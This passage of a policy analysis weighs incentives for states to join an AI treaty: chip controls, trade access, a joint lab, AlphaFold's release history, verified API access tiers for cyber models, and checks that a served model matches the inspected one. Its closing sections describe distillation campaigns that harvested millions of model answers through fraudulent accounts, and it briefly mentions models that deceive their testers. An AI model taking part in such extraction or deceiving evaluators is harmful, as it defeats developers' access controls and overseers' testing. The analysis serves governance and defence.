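Controlling chips would not be enough to sustain the halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after two years a cluster would need only a ninth of today's computing power to produce an equally capable model in the same time. Members would therefore also have to ban much of the research that improves general AI models, which would add a lot to *c* for any country with a strong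 AI research community.

### Access to members' markets

Governments could also make AI safety a condition of ordinary trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own civilian developers, and the organisation would check whether the state met a common minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting chips and other specialised inputs to those states. The proposal follows the model of international civil aviation and shipping bodies.

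An import ban hurts the importing country too, so each member would rather leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues propose eventually making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from uncertified states would risk its own market access. States would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them. This partly solves the problem in the simulation by Buchner and colleagues, where members would not carry out their threat to exclude the United States, but the organisation would still have to be willing to refuse certification to a large economy.

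Market access is the safest of the rewards, since it gives the recipient no model or chip to misuse. It also matters to states that export a lot but have little use for a frontier model. Poorer states could join cheaply if the organisation monitored companies on their behalf, as Trager and colleagues suggest. The main difficulty is that customs officers can't tell by inspecting a shipment whether someone used AI to design or produce it. If whole countries were certified, officers wouldn't have to assess individual AI systems, but they would still need to know whether a product's supply chain included AI from an uncertified state. As more industries use AI, a ban on such products would cover more trade and become more expensive to enforce.

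The best evidence on which treaties work gives this approach some support. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of the 82 better studies among 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their goals. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature drafters control that seemed able to make other kinds of treaty more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore tell policymakers that such mechanisms could improve environmental agreements, among others.

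However, the success of trade treaties is weak evidence that trade would work as a reward for joining an AI treaty. A trade treaty succeeds if its members trade more, which is usually what they wanted when they signed. Under an AI treaty, governments would have to restrain a profitable industry, as they often must under environmental treaties, most of which have had disappointing results.

The result on enforcement is more relevant, because import bans and chip embargoes are ways to enforce a treaty, but a joint lab can also enforce one by closing a member's API account. The review doesn't compare trade rewards with shared research, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It also found that successful treaties work through socialisation and shared norms more than through long legal processes. If anything, this slightly favours a joint lab, where officials and scientists from member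 states would work together every day.

### Chips compared with API access

Chips and API access differ most in what happens after a member receives them.

| Question | AI chips | API access to a joint lab's model |
|---|---|---|
| Can members shut out non-members? | Yes, while members control the supply chain and limit smuggling | Yes, though users can resell or copy answers |
| Can suppliers withdraw the benefit after delivery? | They can refuse new chips, but need a working remote switch to disable old ones | Yes, immediately |
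| Can the recipient build its own models? | Yes, unless inspectors or features of the chip prevent it | Not directly, though it can distill the lab's model into one trained elsewhere |
| Does the reward need a joint lab? | No | Yes, if the lab is to be the only source; otherwise companies can supply similar access |

The best argument for chips is that they give a country independence. It can run open models on its own territory, adapt them to its own languages and keep sensitive data at home, without a foreign operator seeing each request. Governments that value technological self-determination should therefore prefer chips to an API. Chips also already exist, and suppliers can start offering them without first agreeing on who will govern a laboratory.

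But independence is a drawback if a member leaves. O'Keefe warns that a state could abandon the agreement and keep its chips and model weights, so benefits must both empower recipients and be robust to their defection. Chips meet the first requirement better than the second. An expelled member with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Those chips would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give.

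Belfield points out that chips quickly become outdated. Old chips are a serious handicap in a race where everyone else keeps getting better ones, but much less of one for a state that only wants to cross a fixed compute threshold. Under a halt like MIRI's, an old cluster would remain dangerous for as long as it worked, and would become more dangerous if algorithms improved.

A remote switch could solve this problem. Belfield describes a small processor on each chip that would require a regularly renewed, cryptographically signed certificate. Without the certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. Other features could limit how many chips a user can connect, or require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. These features still need development. Scher and colleagues would rely on physical inspections at first, because they doubt that remote methods would be reliable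 while the chips' locations are unknown. An owner could, for instance, decline to update a chip's software. A chip that a foreign supplier can turn off also gives a country much less of the independence that made chips attractive.

The main argument for API access is that the operator keeps control. The model never leaves the operator's computers, so an expelled member loses access at once and keeps only the answers it has collected. An API also suits countries that lack the electricity and engineers to run a data centre. API access is the better reward if the main worry is that members will leave the treaty and build something dangerous, but chips are better for a government that worries mainly about depending on foreigners.

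A treaty could offer members both chips and access to a joint project's models. Belfield's fourth institution, after domestic regulation, the agency and the chip agreement, is a development project run by the United States with its allies and leading companies. The project could give users in participating countries API access, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would run the model under monitoring. Countries might have to sign the chip agreement to participate. The project would get the newest chips first and could later pass them to licensed organisations in member states. This allocation would displace private developers from the frontier without a legal ban.

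This project would be less of a joint lab than TAISC's or MAGIC's. Belfield expects the United States to make the main decisions and consult its allies, who would be free to withdraw. He excludes China because of the risk of espionage and calls a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable; Goldstein and Salib hold the opposite view. He ranks the allied project above private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but below both on feasibility.

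### Incentive or coercion

Critics can object that a state threatened with the loss of chips or markets is being coerced, not rewarded. The distinction is more than verbal because, in the participation condition, a threat can make a state join by lowering *o* without raising *m*. For example, with invented values of *m* = 6, *o* = 4, *d* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 3, the gain from joining is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.3, which is less than *c*, so the state stays out. If members then cut off its chips and *o* falls to 2, the gain rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 = 4.1 and the state joins.

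But as a member, the state can expect 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 − 3 = 3.1, compared with the 4 it had before anyone proposed a treaty. Joining leaves it worse off than it was then unless the safety it gains from other countries' restraint is worth at least 0.9. A joint lab that raised *m* without cutting anyone off could not make a state worse off in this way, because states could decline the offer and keep what they had.

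Belfield accepts that the chip agreement, like the nuclear non-proliferation regime, could unfairly divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He expects large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent it. He replies that export controls already exist, and that the agreement would at least give countries a way to get them lifted. This is a good reply for China, which by his account had already lost access to the most advanced chips by 2024. It is much weaker for a country that could still buy them, because the agreement would place a new restriction on it.

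O'Keefe relies more on compensation. He thinks likely recipients should take the lead in deciding which benefits the scheme offers, and he wants procedures that stop powerful members from acting alone. If the benefits were generous enough, members would be better off with the treaty than without it, and the threat would matter only to states that wanted to avoid regulation. He doesn't guarantee this, and he notes that some in the Global South already feel that the benefit-sharing programmes of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, have fallen short. He also notes that arms control bodies have often lacked money.

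Scher and colleagues defend denying chips to non-members on safety grounds. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no state can reasonably claim a right to unsupervised chips. If they are right about the danger, denial is closer to quarantine than to extortion. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see denial as coercion. If it joined under that pressure, inspectors would have to watch it more closely than a member that joined willingly.

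States coerced by chip controls also have a strong reason to escape them. Belfield expects the controls to encourage smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and domestic chip industries. In 2024, however, he judged that smuggling was small and that self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his scheme unless China became a member.

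## AlphaFold: publishing a model's results while holding back the model

A joint lab that didn't want to hand out chips or models could run its models itself and give members the results. Google DeepMind has done this with AlphaFold, its family of programs for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has also offered a hosted service and released weights under restrictions. Its choices since 2021 are the best available evidence on what each kind of sharing gives users and how much advantage the developer keeps.

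### From open data to a closed model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that working out one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost about $100,000. Scientists have solved about 130,000 structures in half a century. In a blind test in late 2020, AlphaFold 2's predicted structures scored nearly 90 on average. The assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result.

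| Date | Release | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | AlphaFold 2 | The code and 365,000 predicted structures |
| July 2022 | Larger AlphaFold database | More than 200 million predicted structures |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | A web server with a daily limit, but no code |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | The code, and weights on request for academic use |
| February 2026 | IsoDDE, a drug-design system | A technical report |

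The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental research body, hosts the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* through its bioinformatics institute, EMBL-EBI. In September 2026 the database held over 260 million predictions, and anyone could use them, even commercially, if they gave credit.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, which made it much more valuable commercially. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was already using it to look for medicines. At first, outsiders could use it only through a web server, which limited them to non-commercial work, ten predictions a day and a short list of small molecules that left out most possible drugs. DeepMind said this arrangement struck the right balance between research access and its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein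 prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

Scientists objected that they couldn't check the published results. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* recounts that hundreds signed a petition. DeepMind released the code and weights six months after the paper, but Google still decides who gets the weights. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that the terms limit both the weights and the model's output to non-commercial use.

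Isomorphic has shared far less about IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a test of predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins. However, its 27-page report reveals little about the method, and a researcher blogging as amorehead points out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that nobody outside the company can verify the claims without at least an API. A joint lab that kept a model entirely to itself would have similar trouble convincing governments that membership was worth having.

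*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) cited AlphaFold's free predictions as a sign that developers of powerful AI may want to share its benefits widely. The later releases suggest that developers become less willing to share as a model becomes more profitable. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reports that even the decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google. DeepMind does still share results, though. In September 2026 it published the predicted effects of 9 billion single-letter changes to human DNA, which Qubit's *Az emberi genom AI-atlaszával rukkolt elő a Google DeepMind* (2026) describes as free for non-commercial use. Governments would own a joint lab, but many of them have drug industries to protect and might act much as Google has.

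### What researchers gained from the database

More than three million people in over 190 countries have used the database, according to EMBL. Usage figures don't measure whether the predictions improved anyone's research, so Hill and Stein looked for an effect on what scientists study. They examined about 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. The predictions added little for proteins that already had a structure and a lot for the rest, so the first group could serve as a comparison group.

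After July 2021, research on the previously unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones. By 2024 the difference exceeded 35 per cent, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study. These figures exclude papers that only report a structure. DeepMind released the code in the same month as the first predictions, so the figures don't strictly isolate the effect of the database. But most biologists would find looking up a structure much easier than running the model.

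Experimental work continued at about the same rate. Hill and Stein found that scientists were using predictions as starting templates when they turned X-ray data into a structure. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins had stopped.

The evidence on medicine is weaker. Hill and Stein saw no increase in early-stage drug experiments on the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. Their data are noisy and omit experiments that companies keep private. They also think drug research may follow once biologists understand what these proteins do. But a government that had joined a treaty in the hope of new drugs would have had little to show its voters after those three years.

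Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, are more positive. They found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures, and that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to it. Google DeepMind supported the study, which Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* describes as an independent assessment. A larger problem is that productive researchers may have adopted the tool sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers with similar earlier careers to reduce this bias. But Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total number of experimental structures, so some of the difference probably reflects who adopted AlphaFold rather than its effect on their work.

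A dataset can be worth having, so *m* in the participation condition, *d*(*m* − *o*) + *s* > *c*, could be large for a country with good biology departments. But AlphaFold's database would have been useless as an incentive to join a treaty, because everyone could download it, which made *o* equal to *m*.

### Questions the database could not answer

The database covers proteins that scientists have already catalogued. Someone designing a new enzyme must run a model to predict its shape, because its chain of amino acids isn't in any catalogue. A chemist with a new drug candidate must also run a model to predict how it binds to a protein, because there are far too many possible pairs of proteins and small molecules for anyone to compute them all in advance.

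Even for natural proteins, a fixed set of predictions goes out of date. AZoLifeSciences' *AlphaSync Brings Continuous Updates to Global Protein Structure Predictions* (2025) explains that the database doesn't update automatically when scientists discover a protein or correct a sequence, so somebody has to run the model again.

AlphaFold 2's users could do that themselves because they had the code. AlphaFold 3's first users depended on the server, which drug companies couldn't use. Without the weights, users also couldn't retrain the model for a particular purpose. Companies pay for this kind of work. For example, Boltz (2026) announced a deal with the drugmaker Takeda in which its scientists will adjust its models for specific drug targets. A joint lab could meet some of these needs by taking requests from members, but a company might not want to tell a lab run by foreign governments which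 molecule it was working on.

### How quickly others reproduced AlphaFold 3

Withholding AlphaFold 3 didn't keep others behind for long. The American start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1, in September 2024, four months after DeepMind's paper. The company reported that Chai-1 placed small molecules correctly on proteins in 77 per cent of cases in a standard test, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November 2024, with code and weights that companies could use, and ByteDance described its own version, Protenix, in January 2025.

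These developers chose their own tests, so a near-tie on one test doesn't prove that the models were equally good. By February 2026, though, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported that models modelled on AlphaFold 3 had "come close to fully matching its performance". One of them, Boltz-2, could also predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub claimed that its open-source model ESMFold2 had surpassed AlphaFold 3. DeepMind's exclusive advantage therefore lasted between four months and two years, depending on how close a substitute a user needed.

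Imitators were helped a lot by DeepMind's journal article describing its method and by the experimental structures needed for training, which are public because journals have required scientists to deposit them since the 1990s. Isomorphic kept IsoDDE's method secret, and the model seems to have been harder to match. Five months after Isomorphic announced it, Aureka (2026) claimed only that its open-source model, OpenDDE, "narrows the gap" on selected tests. Keeping the method secret probably delays imitators longer than keeping the weights secret. But researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and almost a quarter of those behind AlphaFold have left DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

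Training a model of this kind also takes fairly little compute. Aureka used about 414,000 GPU-hours, which a country with 1,000 suitable chips could provide in 17 days. If those chips were H100s performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. TAISC would let only the joint lab do a run of that size, so the treaty itself would stop companies in member states from copying the lab's scientific models. MAGIC's threshold is slightly higher, so it would allow companies to do such runs. Neither treaty could bind a country that hadn't signed it.

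For narrow scientific models, a joint lab should expect a lead of perhaps a year or two. It could keep *m* above *o* only by continually producing better models. Its lead in general-purpose frontier models might last longer, because they cost far more to train and much of their training data is private.

### Why a dataset makes a poor membership benefit

Anyone can download the AlphaFold database in bulk, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bordin, 2026) notes that other major databases have built it into their own services. If Google and EMBL-EBI closed the site, researchers would still have their copies. A joint lab would have the same problem if it expelled a member, which could keep its copy of the results and share it with anyone.

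The lab could attach a stricter licence. AlphaFold 3's terms, for example, forbid using its output to train a similar model. Such a licence may well deter a drug company that fears a lawsuit, but it is much less likely to deter a government that has just left the treaty.

Models can learn from predicted protein structures. AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on its own most confident predictions, and in 2022 Meta used about 12 million AlphaFold 2 predictions to help train a rival model, ESMFold. Publishing a model's predictions can therefore pass on some of its ability even if the lab never releases the model.

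One possible answer is to make updates the main benefit of membership, so that a state that left would have only an old edition. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* suggest that this would give members only a weak reason to stay. Between version 4, from 2022, and version 6, from 2025, EMBL-EBI added about 66 million structures and removed 39 million. But 175 million stayed the same, so someone with the old edition already had 73 per cent of the new one. Updates would matter more in a fast-moving subject, such as tracking a new virus, or weather forecasting, where yesterday's data are nearly worthless.

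Rivals can also produce a substitute without copying anything. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that Biohub used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures, more than four times as many as the AlphaFold database holds. Other scientists still have to check the accuracy of Biohub's predictions, especially for unusual proteins.

The lab could keep tighter control by storing the dataset on its own computers and letting members search it. A member could still save the answers, but it would have to request them one at a time, and the lab could notice if it requested millions. Scientists could no longer analyse the whole collection at once, though, which was much of what made AlphaFold's database so useful.

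### Which datasets should a joint lab share?

A joint lab would produce several kinds of data, and they need different rules.

| Dataset | Value to members | Danger if it spreads | Can the lab exclude non-members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific predictions | High for states with strong research laboratories | Usually low, but high for some work on pathogens | Only from updates and new requests |
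| Safety evaluations | High for any government that regulates or uses AI | Low for conclusions, high for details of working attacks | Partly, but members would be less safe |
| Training data | High for states with AI developers | High, because rivals could build better models | No, once one copy leaks |
| Records of model behaviour | High for safety researchers and for members supervising the lab | High, because they contain confidential requests and reusable answers | Yes, if people can read them only at the lab |

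Scientific predictions are the best candidates for wide release, though they can still be dangerous. In 2026 EMBL-EBI and its partners added predicted complexes from viruses that infect people to the AlphaFold Database, to support work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Most of this data is ordinary biology. A list of mutations that would help a virus escape a vaccine would be much more dangerous, and the joint lab would have to review such data before sharing it, even with members.

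Members may also find it hard to withhold harmless predictions. The AlphaFold database has a collection on neglected tropical diseases, for example. Few governments would want to deny a poor country data like this because it hadn't signed an AI treaty, so the threat to exclude non-members is least believable for the data that would do the most good.

Training data is nearly the opposite case, and the lab should generally withhold it. A carefully filtered collection of text, or a set of worked solutions written by the lab's own model, could save a rival developer years of effort. Members couldn't legally use the data to train anything above the compute threshold, so it would have limited lawful value to them, but it would be extremely useful to a state planning to leave the treaty. Some data would be harmless to share, such as text in languages that commercial developers neglect, which could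 be very useful to low-income members.

Records of model behaviour include users' requests, the model's answers, the actions it took and any failures that staff noticed. Researchers need them to find out how a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and member governments need them to check the lab's claims. But the answers are useful for distilling the model, and the requests could reveal what another member's companies or ministries were working on. Letting approved researchers read the records at the lab, without taking copies away, would preserve most of their value for supervision.

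### Why safety results should go to everyone

Safety evaluations, like the safety methods that TAISC's lab would develop, make a poor reward for joining because members are safer when outsiders have them too. If a company in a non-member state doesn't know that a training method produces models that deceive their testers, it may keep using the method and cause an accident that harms members. A lab can withhold a protein dataset, by contrast, without making its members less safe.

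Withholding a safety result could still make sense if it made an outsider likely enough to join. Suppose that members gain *B* if the outsider joins and lose *h* if it stays out without the result, and that it certainly won't join if it can have the result for free. If withholding the result gives a probability *p* that the outsider joins, members expect a net gain of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*h* from withholding and zero from sharing. With invented values of *B* = 10 and *h* = 2, withholding is better than sharing only if *p* is greater than one in six.

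A state with frontier developers would have to give up an enormous industry to join, and hardly any single safety result would persuade it to do so. A state without them would give up less, but it also has less use for advice on training frontier models. For most safety results *p* will be close to zero, and the lab should publish them. Publication then raises *m* and *o* by the same amount, so these results don't affect the first term of the participation condition.

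Sharing results with everyone does not require publishing them all at once. If evaluators find a way to make a widely used model help with a cyberattack, they should tell its developer first and publish the details after the developer has fixed the problem. They should also keep some test questions private, because developers could train their models to pass a test whose questions were public.

The lab could still reserve some related services for members. Its testers could examine a member country's own systems, train its regulators, or investigate a problem its government was worried about. These services take staff time, so the lab can easily refuse them to outsiders, and a small country with no evaluators of its own might value them more than the published reports.

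## Supplying a model through a verified API

With API access, members send their own questions to a model that stays on the joint lab's computers. Unlike a dataset, the model can answer questions that nobody anticipated. The lab can also cut off a member that leaves the treaty, whereas it couldn't take back a dataset. Shevlane (2022) named the general approach in *Structured Access*. He points out that a trained model is both a file and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

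With structured access, a developer can allow some uses and refuse others, change the rules later, and shut out anyone who breaks them. Releasing only part of a model rarely gives the developer the same control. Shevlane's example is a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

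Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls determine who can use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, which would free them from the use controls. OpenAI's GPT-3 service was an early example. The company let customers extract keywords from text, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as social media posts, case by case.

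### From nomination to suspension

A joint lab would also have to give governments a role. If it combined Shevlane's controls with the practice of AI companies in 2026, it might work like this:

1. A member state nominates organisations, such as ministries, hospitals, universities and companies, and names an office that answers for their conduct.
2. The lab checks each user's identity, the organisation's legal existence, and what the organisation wants the model for.
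3. The lab issues credentials that work only for the approved people, projects and functions.
4. The user sends a request. The model answers it on the lab's machines, filters block forbidden requests, and only the answer travels back.
5. The lab counts the user's requests against a quota and logs them. Software searches the logs for signs of misuse, and staff review what it flags.
6. If the user breaks the rules, the lab suspends the user, the organisation or, in a serious case, the whole member state.

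Verified API access requires checking who each user is and what they want the model for. Governments could do much of this cheaply, since they already register companies and issue passports. But a government that wanted to misuse the model would vouch for its own agents, so the lab would need to judge each user's purpose itself. The treaty could also cut a state's quota when its nominees cheat, which would give honest governments a reason to nominate carefully.

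Suspending a user and expelling a state need different procedures. Staff must be able to block a dangerous user within minutes, without waiting for a committee. Expelling a state is a political decision, and members would probably want to vote on it. If staff could do both at will, governments would have less confidence in delivery, which is *d* in the participation condition.

### Who got the strongest cyber models in 2026

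The closest working examples come from computer security. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as much as the people who repair those flaws. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided to give their strongest cyber capabilities only to users they had verified.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, in over fifteen countries, provided they met its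 security requirements.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top level of its broader *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which has had two levels, Blue and Red, since August.

| Level | Who can apply | What the developer allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
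| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Break-in tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with some exceptions | Authorised break-in tests, using specialised cyber models |

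The checks get stricter with each level. An individual who applies for Anthropic's Defense level shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use, and must supply evidence of their security work, such as accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to pass an identity check and use a physical security key.

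Approved customers still cannot use every function. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every access level. OpenAI's Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model. Blue customers can use the general model Astra, but it refuses their requests as much as it refuses the public's.

Access levels can differ greatly in what they allow. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced work, such as developing a chain of exploits. The specialised model available at the Red level completed 95.0 per cent, while a general model completed 2.0 per cent for Blue customers and 1.5 per cent for everyone else. OpenAI ran the test itself, and measured whether the model complied, not whether the attack worked. The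 test also left out the routine defensive tasks for which Blue access is most useful. Even so, a treaty that promised members "verified access" without specifying which functions it covered could give them very little more than the public has.

A developer can offer several levels of access with a single model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted users that differs from the public Claude Fable 5.2 only in its safeguards. A joint lab could similarly let a hospital, a university and a national security agency use different capabilities of the same model.

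Anthropic also lets customers benefit from its restricted models without querying them freely. An approved security firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf, provided its staff review the work and the customer never sees the model's raw output. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers run Mythos 5 inside a scanning product, which takes in their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A joint lab could use the same approach for members it trusted less, since a finished report is harder to misuse than an open-ended conversation.

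Both companies keep full discretion over who gets access. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this arrangement as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A government that had restrained its own industry in return for access would want a written right to it, a deadline for decisions and a body to which it could appeal.

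Shevlane anticipated the complaint about power. He says democratising AI can mean letting many people use it or letting users collectively influence how it works and who gets it. Publishing the weights achieves the first but undermines the second, because nobody can then enforce a common rule. He suggests a central body that would host models from many developers and set standards for access. A joint lab whose members voted on the rules would be similar, though a small state with one vote in forty might not feel much more powerful than a customer.

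### Verifying the model that answers

"Verified" can also refer to the model instead of the user, meaning that members confirm that the model answering their requests is the one their inspectors examined. Neither Anthropic's programme nor OpenAI's is designed to prove this. A joint lab's members would have good reason to want proof, because the lab might quietly give some of them a cheaper model, or a change made after the inspection might introduce a dangerous ability.

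A fairly direct method uses cryptography. After the inspection, inspectors run the file of weights through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one number. When the lab's machines load the weights, a security chip computes the fingerprint again and signs a report. The member's software checks the signature before sending any requests. Everyone has to trust the company that made the chip, and a sufficiently skilled attacker with physical access might forge the chip's reports.

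Members could also test the model from outside by sending it the same questions that inspectors had put to the approved copy and comparing the answers statistically. Three Stanford researchers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin, tried this in 2024 on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that were distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released. Such a test is cheap and needs no special hardware, but it would probably miss a change that affected only a few rare subjects, which might be the important ones.

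A fingerprint of the weights alone wouldn't be enough either. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would presumably have the same fingerprint, even though one refuses requests that the other answers. Axios also reports that when users ask the earlier Fable 5 about some high-risk subjects, Anthropic passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Inspectors would therefore have to approve the filters, standing instructions and rules for passing requests on, and the signed report would have to cover all of them. The lab would then need new approval whenever it changed a filter, which would be inconvenient in ordinary times and dangerous during an attack. Members might let the lab tighten safeguards immediately and require approval only to loosen them.

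### How much ability leaks through the answers

Keeping the weights on the lab's machines doesn't prevent distillation, which developers said was happening on a large scale by 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI made similar accusations to a congressional committee that month.

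Later reports gave larger numbers. Lawfare describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to a news story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd. The periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

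These accusations come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that China publicly rejects such claims. They also measure traffic rather than ability gained. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but couldn't quantify them precisely.

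*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies claim that distillation shortens development significantly, but they give no measurement. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1. Perhaps they meant later updates of V3.

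Experiments give a better idea of how much ability can pass from one model to another. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions it had generated while developing its much larger R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error instead, it solved 47 per cent.

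Earlier results were weaker. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as the original, but more careful tests showed that they had copied its style and very little of its knowledge. The imitations improved mainly on tasks that the collected answers covered heavily.

The two results are compatible. Distillation seems to work well when the second model already knows a lot and the answers focus on a particular skill, such as mathematics or programming, but it is a poor way to acquire broad knowledge. DeepSeek could also train on its own model's complete reasoning, whereas most commercial services show users only a summary, so an outsider would probably gain less from the same number of answers.

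A compute threshold would not stop this. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the company trained on them twice, for a total of 8 billion tokens, the training would have taken about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹), or 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a sixtieth of the 10²³ FLOP at which TAISC would reserve development for the joint lab, and far below the limit that Scher and colleagues would set on further training of existing models. A member could distil the lab's model into an open one without breaking either rule, so the treaty would have to ban distillation separately.

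Checking users' identities would remove some of the problem. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the companies it accused got access through false accounts and resellers. Outsiders would find this harder if every account belonged to a nominated organisation. Identity checks are much less useful against a member state that tells its own approved organisations to collect the model's answers. Tom's Hardware reports that developers have bought records of other people's legitimate conversations, so a member's users could leak the model's ability by selling their old chats.

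The lab's main defence would be to look for patterns across accounts. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by the volume and repetition of the requests, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. But when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

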